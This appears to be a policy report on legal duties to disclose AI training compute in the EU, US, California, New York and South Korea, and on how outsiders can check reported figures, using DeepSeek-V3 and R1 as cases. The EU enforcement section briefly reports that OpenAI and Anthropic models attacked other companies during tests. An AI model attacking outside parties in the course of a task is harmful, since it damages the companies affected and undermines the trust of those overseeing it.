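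A developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Act treats this as an exception, and the developer has to provide the evidence. Its most promising argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. It can support this with benchmark scores or, if training hasn't finished, with forecasts from smaller models. The European Commission strongly advises adding the architecture, the number of parameters, the number of training examples and the training techniques. A developer that contests the classification will therefore probably disclose the numbers used to calculate its compute as well as the total.

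The European Commission says that "the most advanced models" doesn't refer to a fixed level of capability, so the standard of comparison changes as the frontier advances. The Commission also says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. The case for Merlin, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would therefore be stronger than the case for Kestrel. It would also be stronger in 2027 than in 2023, when GPT-4 was at the frontier with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

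Strong safeguards don't help a developer's case because, in the Commission's view, the model still poses the risks that the safeguards are there to reduce. The developer must carry out its additional duties while it waits for an answer. If the Commission intends to reject the developer's arguments, it first sends a draft decision and lets the developer respond. If it accepts them, the additional duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision if the original information was misleading.

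If the Commission has designated a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons.

### Who signed the code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

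A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. Meta and xAI, which makes the Grok models, must keep a file under Article 53 like the others, but neither has promised to use the form. The European Commission expects companies outside the code to explain how they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with those in the code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. It will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, and it may reduce a signatory's fine in recognition of what the company has done.

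Signing the code has had little connection to how open a company is with the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and publish no compute totals for their leading models, while Meta, which has published far more, didn't sign. A company can sign and still keep its exact compute figure from the public, because the form requires it to give that figure only to the AI Office, and only on request.

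### Notifications and the public list

The European Commission reports that the AI Office has received information from developers and discussed compliance with them since August 2025. There seems to be no official count of the notifications. The Commission expected any company that was training a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025, and planned to release it later, to send a notification within two weeks, so some should have arrived early. The number has probably grown a good deal since. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) said in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

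Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has published such a list. Its online edition of the article links to the guidelines but not to a list.

Such a list would be useful even without figures. Outsiders would no longer have to guess whether a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro is in the category, and they would notice if a well-known model was missing. They would still learn nothing definite about a model's training compute, since its legal category doesn't show whether it is above or below the threshold.

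### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission couldn't enforce the duties during the first year they applied. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce risks, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The Commission used the first of these powers within weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the Union, dates the first requests to 24 August.

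Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other covered training data summaries and copyright, and went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Neither description mentions training compute, but the subject may still have come up. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expected companies to have checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk, and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions.

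The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. In October, a news agency report on the Swiss financial site cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, identified two of them as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked other companies during tests. These attacks probably explain why the early requests focused on security. They also led to the Commission's sharpest public statement so far, when a spokesman said on 11 September that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

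The Commission was still reviewing the replies in mid-October, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab 48 (*قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, and the Commission doesn't appear to have fined any developer under these rules yet. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could help it learn about a large training run that a developer hasn't reported.

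The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Hiding a compute figure from the Commission would expose a developer of that size to a large fine for little gain, since the Commission must keep the figure confidential anyway.

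### The threshold and the older models

The notification threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, as far as public records show. Under *Article 51* of the Act, the Commission must amend it by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The internal note that LexisNexis describes listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, but by April the Commission hadn't committed to a change. A higher threshold would mean fewer notifications. At 10^26 FLOP, for instance, neither Kestrel nor Merlin would require one, and the Commission would have to ask for their compute figures.

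Lawmakers changed other parts of the Act in a package of 8 July 2026, but the notification procedure appears unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the package with the original text.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This deadline applies to almost all of the 33 models that Epoch AI had estimated by mid-2025 were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3. The AI Office may not receive documentation that meets the Act's requirements for these models until then.

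The later deadline applies to an older model throughout its lifecycle, which the Commission says includes any further training by the developer. A company that keeps improving a model from early 2025 could therefore argue that even a version released in 2026 has until August 2027. OpenAI couldn't make this argument for GPT-6 Astra, because it has stated that Astra isn't a modification of an earlier model. OpenAI almost certainly trained Astra with more than 10^25 FLOP. If it also offers Astra in Europe, the Commission should already have received the training compute figure, which OpenAI has not published.

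## What United States and South Korean law requires developers to report

For about a year, the United States government required developers to report on their largest training runs. President Trump ended that requirement in January 2025. California, New York and South Korea have since adopted laws that assign duties to developers based on training compute, but none appears to specifically require developers to publish or file the compute figure.

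### The federal duty under Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. The order (Federal Register, 2023) covered companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. These are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health.

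Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from attack, who owned and held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, including any tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

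The order also required anyone who owned a computing cluster with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. It didn't specify a number format, so the threshold was equivalent to about 101,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit peak or half as many at their 8-bit peak. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, which have about a sixth of the threshold speed at 16-bit. A cluster at the threshold, running at 40% utilisation, would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

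The order called for cluster owners to report the computing power of their hardware, but it didn't list a model's total training compute among the items to report. A company could have included that total when describing its training activities, and the Commerce Department was free to ask for it.

The order also required the department to propose a rule under which American cloud companies would have had to report any foreign customer that used a large cluster to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The government would then have learned about some training runs from the cloud company instead of the developer.

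### The reporting rule proposed in 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. In September it proposed replacing the one-time survey with a permanent quarterly reporting requirement (Federal Register, 2024).

Under the proposal, a developer conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months, would have had to email the Bureau by the 15th of January, April, July and October. The Bureau would then have sent questions, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct any incomplete answers and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. A developer with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

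If a developer had decided by April 2025 to start a covered run that September, the Bureau would have learned of it from the notice due on 15 April, which covered plans up to 15 October. That was more than four months before the run began. Notice could come just as early under the European duty, but the deadline there depends on when the developer knows the model will pass the threshold, a date outsiders would find hard to establish.

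The Bureau told developers to count a combined multiplication and addition as two operations. It also applied the threshold to a "training run", whereas the executive order had applied it to a model, which left unclear whether separate stages of training should be added together. Osprey, the invented model from earlier sections, took 8.1 × 10^25 operations to pre-train and another 2.0 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, for a total just over the 10^26 threshold. If each stage is a separate run, neither exceeds the threshold, and Osprey's developer would have had nothing to report. California's counting clause avoids this problem because it adds later training to the original run.

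The Bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. The same law prohibits the government from publishing what it collects unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Compute figures sent to the Bureau would therefore have been confidential. The Bureau estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year answering, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies.

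### What companies actually reported

The US government has released almost nothing about the reports it received. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) confirms that companies reported their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they owned. It gives no company names, number of reports or compute figures. It also doesn't establish that anyone reported a run above 10^26 operations, because the Bureau surveyed companies it thought were developing or planning potential dual-use models, and those below the threshold could also respond.

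In July 2024, a journalist asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology for everything that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others had filed under the order (Holmes 2024, *AI disclosures*). The institute belongs to the same department as the Bureau but didn't run the survey. It replied, but none of the filings appears to have become public. A request to the Bureau would probably have been no more successful, given the confidentiality rule.

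President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reported that the revocation halted both the proposed rule and the duty to submit safety test results. Congress had never written the duty into a statute of its own, so a new president could end it by executive order.

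The reporting duty ended just before it would have become more useful. In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with well over the threshold of 10^26 operations. xAI probably did much of the training while the duty was in force and may well have reported it. If so, the Commerce Department may hold an official record of one of the first runs above the threshold, while everyone else relies on Epoch AI's estimate.

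### What California requires instead

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was signed in September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A covered developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

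Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The California Legislature lists seven items for this report:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
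- any general restrictions on its use

Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their own safety framework. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

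Neither list includes training compute. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and one trained with a hundred times as many could have identical entries under all seven headings. The legislators encourage but don't require developers to go further and match industry best practice. In their findings, they call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by frontier developers. They don't explain why developers don't have to report compute, though it is the only number they use to decide who must report.

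California's earlier bill, SB 1047, might have made compute costs public, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the bill capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A court could hardly have set such a penalty without finding out what the developer had spent on compute. SB 53 has a fixed maximum of $1 million per violation, so a court can decide a case without that figure.

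The safety framework that large developers must publish doesn't have to include compute either. It covers ten subjects, such as how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and secures unreleased weights. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, because the duty begins when it makes the model available to others.

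### Redactions and false statements

A developer may redact information from the documents it publishes under the Act to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The Act requires a developer that redacts information to give a reason and to keep the redacted information for five years. But it doesn't require developers to report compute, so a developer can leave the figure out without redacting it or telling anyone. If compute were required, a developer that wanted to hide the figure would have to redact it visibly and explain why. The Act doesn't otherwise require a developer to keep its compute calculation, whereas a company that signs the European code of practice must keep its documentation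 for ten years.

The Act also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. A large frontier developer also must not make such statements about whether it follows its own safety framework. Neither prohibition covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

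Suppose Osprey's developer writes on the model card that training took 5 × 10^25 operations, knowing that the true figure is more than twice that. The Attorney General could try to argue that the false figure made the model seem less dangerous than it is, although on its face the figure isn't a claim about catastrophic risk. The argument would be stronger if the developer had cited the figure as a reason for doing fewer tests. It would be stronger still if the developer's framework required extra tests above 10^26 operations, because the false figure would then imply that the developer had followed its framework when it hadn't.

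A developer that understated its compute to avoid the Act altogether would break a different rule, the requirement to publish a transparency report. To prove the violation, the Attorney General would have to show that the model's training compute exceeded 10^26 operations. The Act has no general procedure for demanding a developer's compute records, so the evidence might have to come from an employee or from the lawsuit itself.

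The civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up with little revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must still publish the seven items, but the Act sets no civil penalty if it doesn't. Whether the developer of Osprey could be fined for an omission therefore depends on its revenue the year before.

### What a Californian report reveals about compute

When a developer publishes a report and states that the Act required it, readers can infer that the model took more than the threshold of 10^26 operations by the developer's own count. Readers still can't tell how far the model exceeded the threshold, which activities the developer included, or whether the developer was being cautious about a model close to the threshold.

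Readers can't draw even that inference from many reports, because the Act lets developers put the required information in a larger document, such as a system card or model card, without labelling it a transparency report. Developers were publishing cards long before the Act, including for models trained with far less than 10^26 operations, so the existence of a card doesn't indicate how much compute a model used. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, covers far more than the seven required items but doesn't disclose training compute.

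If a company states that the Act requires it to publish a safety framework, it has presumably trained or begun to train at least one model above 10^26. The framework doesn't show which model that is, and the model could be on sale, in use only by the company's staff, or still in training. Several companies published such frameworks voluntarily before the law required it, so continuing to publish one isn't an admission that the Act requires them to.

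A missing report is even harder to interpret. The model may be below the threshold, the developer may have broken the law, or the developer may have counted compute more narrowly, as Osprey's developer could by leaving out the answers generated for reinforcement learning.

### How many models and companies are covered?

Commentators have disagreed about whether any model meets California's definition. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current foundation model does, and that the threshold is "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs". It still estimates that about five to eight companies fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

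Published figures alone contradict the claim about orders of magnitude. The total Meta published in 2024 for Llama 3.1 405B is within a factor of three of the threshold, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 is more than four times the threshold.

The Act covers a developer as soon as it begins training a model above 10^26, so in principle it could cover several companies before anyone had finished such a model. But this can't explain the count in the Brookings article, because runs that large would be impossible if the threshold were hundreds of times beyond current training. The article more likely treats revenue above $500 million as a separate way to fall under the law. In the Act, revenue is an additional condition, and a company that meets it but has never started a run above 10^26 has no duties as a frontier developer.

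In *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Shen and Lim instead count three models above the threshold, made by companies "like OpenAI and xAI". Judging by their chart, which uses Epoch AI's data, the three are probably GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4. However, Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 puts GPT-4.5 below the threshold and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above it, so the count could reasonably include Claude Opus 4 instead of GPT-4.5.

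Shen and Lim also misstate the law. They give a maximum fine of $10 million for repeated violations and write that the Attorney General can change the definition of a large developer. The enacted text sets the maximum at $1 million per violation and allows only the Legislature to change the definition. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts would have given the Attorney General that power, so Shen and Lim may have been working from one of them. These mistakes don't affect their count of models, which depends on Epoch AI's estimates.

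Even the federal government was vague in public about how many companies had crossed its very similar threshold. In the Federal Register in September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. Citing Epoch AI, it added that 10^26 operations was more than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use. The Bureau had already surveyed the companies, so it could presumably have given a narrower range. It may have wanted to protect their confidentiality or to allow for training runs still being planned.

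If threshold status were public, these counts would differ by one or two at most. California doesn't require a public list of frontier developers or frontier models, so outsiders have to start from estimates to work out who is covered. The claim that no model is covered has become much harder to defend since 2025. Grok 4 is well above the threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, and GPT-6 Astra very probably is too. But more models are now near or above the threshold, so there are also more cases in which an outsider can't be sure.

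### New York and South Korea

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the original version had a second compute-based test, which covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's. The amended version identifies large developers by revenue instead of compute spending and has much lower penalties. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

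The change made the law easier to apply but removed a reason to disclose compute spending. Listed companies publish their revenue, and private companies' accountants already calculate it. Spending on compute is harder to define because people disagree about how to count shared research and failed runs. A regulator applying the original test would have had to settle those questions and collect the figures.

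South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a level set by decree. Companies must also have a system for responding to safety incidents, and must submit the results of these measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The decree sets the level at 10^26 operations. Under the decree, coverage also depends on how advanced the technology is and how serious its effects could be, so a company can't determine from compute alone whether it is covered.

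| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | South Korea, AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | 10^26, with further conditions |
| Who has to file | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Mainly frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Companies responsible for AI systems above the threshold |
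| What they file | Transparency reports, a safety framework, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | A safety framework and incident reports, among other documents | The results of their safety measures |
| Is training compute a named item? | No | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Who sees the documents | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal risks | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Ministry of Science and ICT |
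| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

South Korea's fine is small enough that a large developer could treat it as a minor expense, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The fine applies mainly to companies that ignore an order to correct a violation, so the government would probably order a late filer to comply before fining it.

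The ministry can still find out more than the Californian public can. A company that files under the safety provisions has in effect told the ministry that its system is above 10^26, and the ministry can ask how the company worked that out. In California, a developer makes that judgement itself and doesn't have to explain it when it publishes the report.

### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government returned to the subject in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which creates a category of "covered frontier model". Officials are to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are in the category. A developer can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases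 the model to other trusted partners. The order doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or approval, and it neither uses training compute to identify covered models nor asks developers to report it.

Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its AI model evaluation framework and would share the details only with selected companies (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Under Biden's order, the companies' reports were secret, but anyone could look up the threshold and compare it with an estimate of a particular model's training compute. Now the public can't see the test and may not learn which models are in the category.

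President Trump has also tried to limit what states can require. His December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directs the Commerce Department to review state AI laws and identify those that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The department can refer a law to a task force that sues states. California's transparency reports are an obvious candidate because the state forces companies to publish them. No compute figures would be lost if a court struck down that requirement, but a state that wanted to add compute to its reports should expect the same objection.

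An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but Congress could. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. Shen and Lim recount that a 2025 attempt to ban state regulation of AI for ten years failed when Republican senators joined Democrats to block it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to create a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI, which could eventually replace some of what the states do. Congress doesn't appear to have passed that bill or a law overriding SB 53.

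The yearly review by California's Department of Technology won't directly add compute to the reports, because it covers only the Act's definitions. The Legislature told the department to align these definitions with any that Congress or a federal agency adopts in a law or regulation, as far as this fits the Act's purposes. If the classified test from the 2026 order became such a definition, the department would have to weigh it against its instruction to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. Outsiders can roughly estimate whether a model took more than 10^26 operations, but they can't run a classified test.

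## How a reported figure can be checked

Outsiders can test a compute figure in three ways. They can check whether it agrees with the developer's other numbers, work out whether the chips could have done that much arithmetic during the training run, or compare it with someone else's records.

| Test | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the developer's other numbers | That the developer hasn't miscalculated or contradicted itself | That the numbers it started from are true |
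| Physical plausibility | That a figure is impossible, or would need more chips, time or money than the developer had | Which of the many possible figures is right |
| Records that the developer doesn't control | That a certain number of chips ran for a certain time | What the chips were calculating, unless the records are very detailed |

### Do DeepSeek-V3's numbers agree?

DeepSeek released its language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Few models have had their training compute examined as closely, because DeepSeek published most of the relevant numbers and its competitors had a strong incentive to look for mistakes.

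The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 for the Chinese market that calculates as fast but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The architecture formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI lists the H800's 16-bit peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second, so the chips could have performed at most 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in those hours at that precision. The implied utilisation is 35%, which is normal for a large run. If DeepSeek had reported a quarter of the hours, the implied utilisation would have been 139% of the 16-bit peak.

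DeepSeek's more detailed figures are also consistent. It reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the 2.664 million GPU-hours it reports for pre-training. On the 2,048 chips it used, that would take about 54 days, which fits its statement that pre-training lasted less than two months. These matches are weak evidence, since DeepSeek may have calculated one number from another.

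The next year, the company's engineers published *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), where they compared two ways of connecting the 2,048 chips and recorded about 273 billion training tokens a day with either. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would again take 54 days. They measured a utilisation of 43.7% when they counted all possible comparisons between tokens in attention, and 38.9% when they left out half of them. That half is unnecessary because a language model predicts each token only from earlier ones.

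DeepSeek-V3 has at least three defensible totals for its training compute. The simple formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The engineers' count of 250 billion operations per token gives 3.7 × 10^24, and counting all of attention raises it to 4.1 × 10^24. All three are less than half the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a separate set of formulas to estimate 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.788 million that DeepSeek reports for all stages of training. The calculation isn't fully independent, because it uses DeepSeek's figure for the model's size.

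Anyone can check the model's size, because DeepSeek released the weights. Epoch AI multiplied the dimensions in the configuration file and found about 650 billion parameters in the experts alone, which fits the stated total of 671 billion. The number of training tokens can't be checked this way. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, accepted DeepSeek's account but noted that outsiders can't verify it. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and GPU-hours as it reported, the implied utilisation would still be 35%, so the calculations above would not reveal the misreporting.

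### The effect of 8-bit training

DeepSeek carried out most of V3's large multiplications in an 8-bit format. The implied utilisation falls from 35% to 17% when measured against the chips' 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI calculated 23% because it assumed a slower variant of the H800, with a peak of 1,500 trillion.

DeepSeek kept attention and several other operations in formats more precise than 8-bit, so the highest speed the chips could have reached lies between the 16-bit and 8-bit peaks. Neither peak is therefore an ideal basis for comparison. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* likewise puts the practical gain from partial 8-bit training at less than a factor of two.

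An outsider with only the GPU-hours to work from, who knew that DeepSeek had used 8-bit training and assumed a typical utilisation of 40%, would estimate 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the pre-training run. That is 2.3 times the result from the architecture formula.

DeepSeek-V3's design explains much of why its utilisation, at 17% or 23%, looks suspiciously low. The model sends each token to eight experts, most of them on other chips. Epoch AI calculated that if all this traffic had used the slower network between servers, delivering the tokens to the experts in the forward pass would have taken more than 11 days. The rest of the traffic could have taken longer than the whole run. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by exchanging data while the chips were calculating, but it had to reserve 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. Epoch AI concluded that the puzzle was why the run had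 cost so much, rather than so little.

### The dispute over $5.6 million

DeepSeek's report also gives a cost of $5.576 million. To calculate it, the company added 119,000 GPU-hours for training on longer texts and 5,000 for post-training to the pre-training total, then multiplied the sum by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. The $5.576 million therefore expresses GPU-hours in dollars and is probably not a sum that anyone paid.

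The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the training of the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled into V3.

The figure became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and people compared the cost with the billions that American companies were spending. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the claim "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" and said DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the final training round, according to Fortune (2025). Patel and colleagues likened citing the figure to quoting one item from a bill of materials as the price of the whole product, and estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Amodei accepted the $6 million figure and objected only to comparing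 it with other companies' total spending.

These critics disputed the figure's meaning rather than its accuracy. DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded research, so on that point the critics were repeating its caveat to people who had missed it.

How much the research would add is uncertain. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. For V3, this would mean about $7–22 million at the same hourly price. Epoch AI's later analysis of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai found that final runs made up 9.6–22.6% of R&D compute spending. The same shares would put DeepSeek's R&D compute spending at $25–58 million. This range is higher partly because it covers all of a company's research, not just the work on one model.

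One accusation did concern DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that, as he understood it, DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but couldn't discuss them because of American export controls. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk replied "Obviously". If DeepSeek had hidden the chips it trained on, the GPU-hours it reported could also be false.

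Later accounts weakened the claim that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Amodei, who had repeated it in interviews, corrected it in his essay. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation, but that only about 10,000 were H100s. DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two companies used them for research, trading and serving customers as well as training. A company with 50,000 chips can still train a model on 2,048 of them. If DeepSeek had secretly used H100s for V3, that would raise questions about export controls but would hardly change the compute, since H100s and H800s calculate at the same speed. To show that 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP was too low, a critic would need evidence of more tokens, and Wang offered none. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported its costs.

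Some people doubted DeepSeek's figure because the model was so good. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and did clearly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the difference to better algorithms, many of which DeepSeek had described in earlier papers.

### An estimate for R1 and DeepSeek's later figure

DeepSeek didn't at first disclose the compute it used to turn V3 into R1. Patel and colleagues suggested that it withheld the number to avoid revealing that it owned more chips than people thought. Epoch AI estimated the number from the training procedure. It used charts in DeepSeek's paper to infer about 8,000 rounds of reinforcement learning and an average answer length of 4,000 tokens. It assumed 1,024 questions per round and 64 answers per question, as in an earlier DeepSeek project. The resulting estimates were 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the main stage of reinforcement learning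 and about $1 million for all the training after V3.

DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that training R1 cost $294,000, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. Epoch AI's estimate was 3.4 times as high.

The $294,000 figure is inconsistent with Epoch AI's estimate. At $2 an hour, it pays for 147,000 GPU-hours. H800s running at their full 16-bit speed for that long would perform 5.2 × 10^23 operations, fewer than Epoch AI had estimated for the main stage alone. Even with 8-bit arithmetic, they would have needed a utilisation of 58% to reach that estimate, more than twice what Epoch AI had calculated for V3. The mistake is more likely to be in Epoch AI's assumptions. Epoch AI had warned that the number of questions and answers per round was its biggest source of uncertainty, and that halving the number of questions would halve the estimate.

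TechSpot's account also leaves part of the cost unexplained. It describes 80 hours of training on 512 chips, or about 41,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $82,000 at $2 an hour. The remaining $212,000 of the $294,000 total presumably paid for other stages. DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100 chips, which it had used for early experiments with smaller models. This confirms that some of the research took place on hardware the company hadn't mentioned, though it doesn't contradict the company's account of the final run.

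### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed models

If a developer publishes no figure, outsiders can still work out which figures are physically possible. Epoch AI does this from the cluster's size and the length of the training run, from the cost, or from benchmark scores.

Cluster size and training time give the best check on a reported figure when both are known. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware and the training time.

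Cost is harder to use because people count different things in it. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's final run at $40 million, counting electricity and the value that the hardware lost during training. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average, and buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training its foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. This is compatible with the $40 million if he included staff and experiments, but converting his figure directly into chip time could easily overestimate the compute.

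In the benchmark method, Epoch AI takes models whose training compute is known and, for each test, draws an S-shaped curve of their scores against their compute. To estimate the compute of a model that hasn't disclosed it, Epoch AI finds the point on each curve that matches the model's score, then takes the median estimate across all the tests. To measure the method's error, it hid the known compute figures and tried to recover them.

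| Model withheld | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 13% too high |
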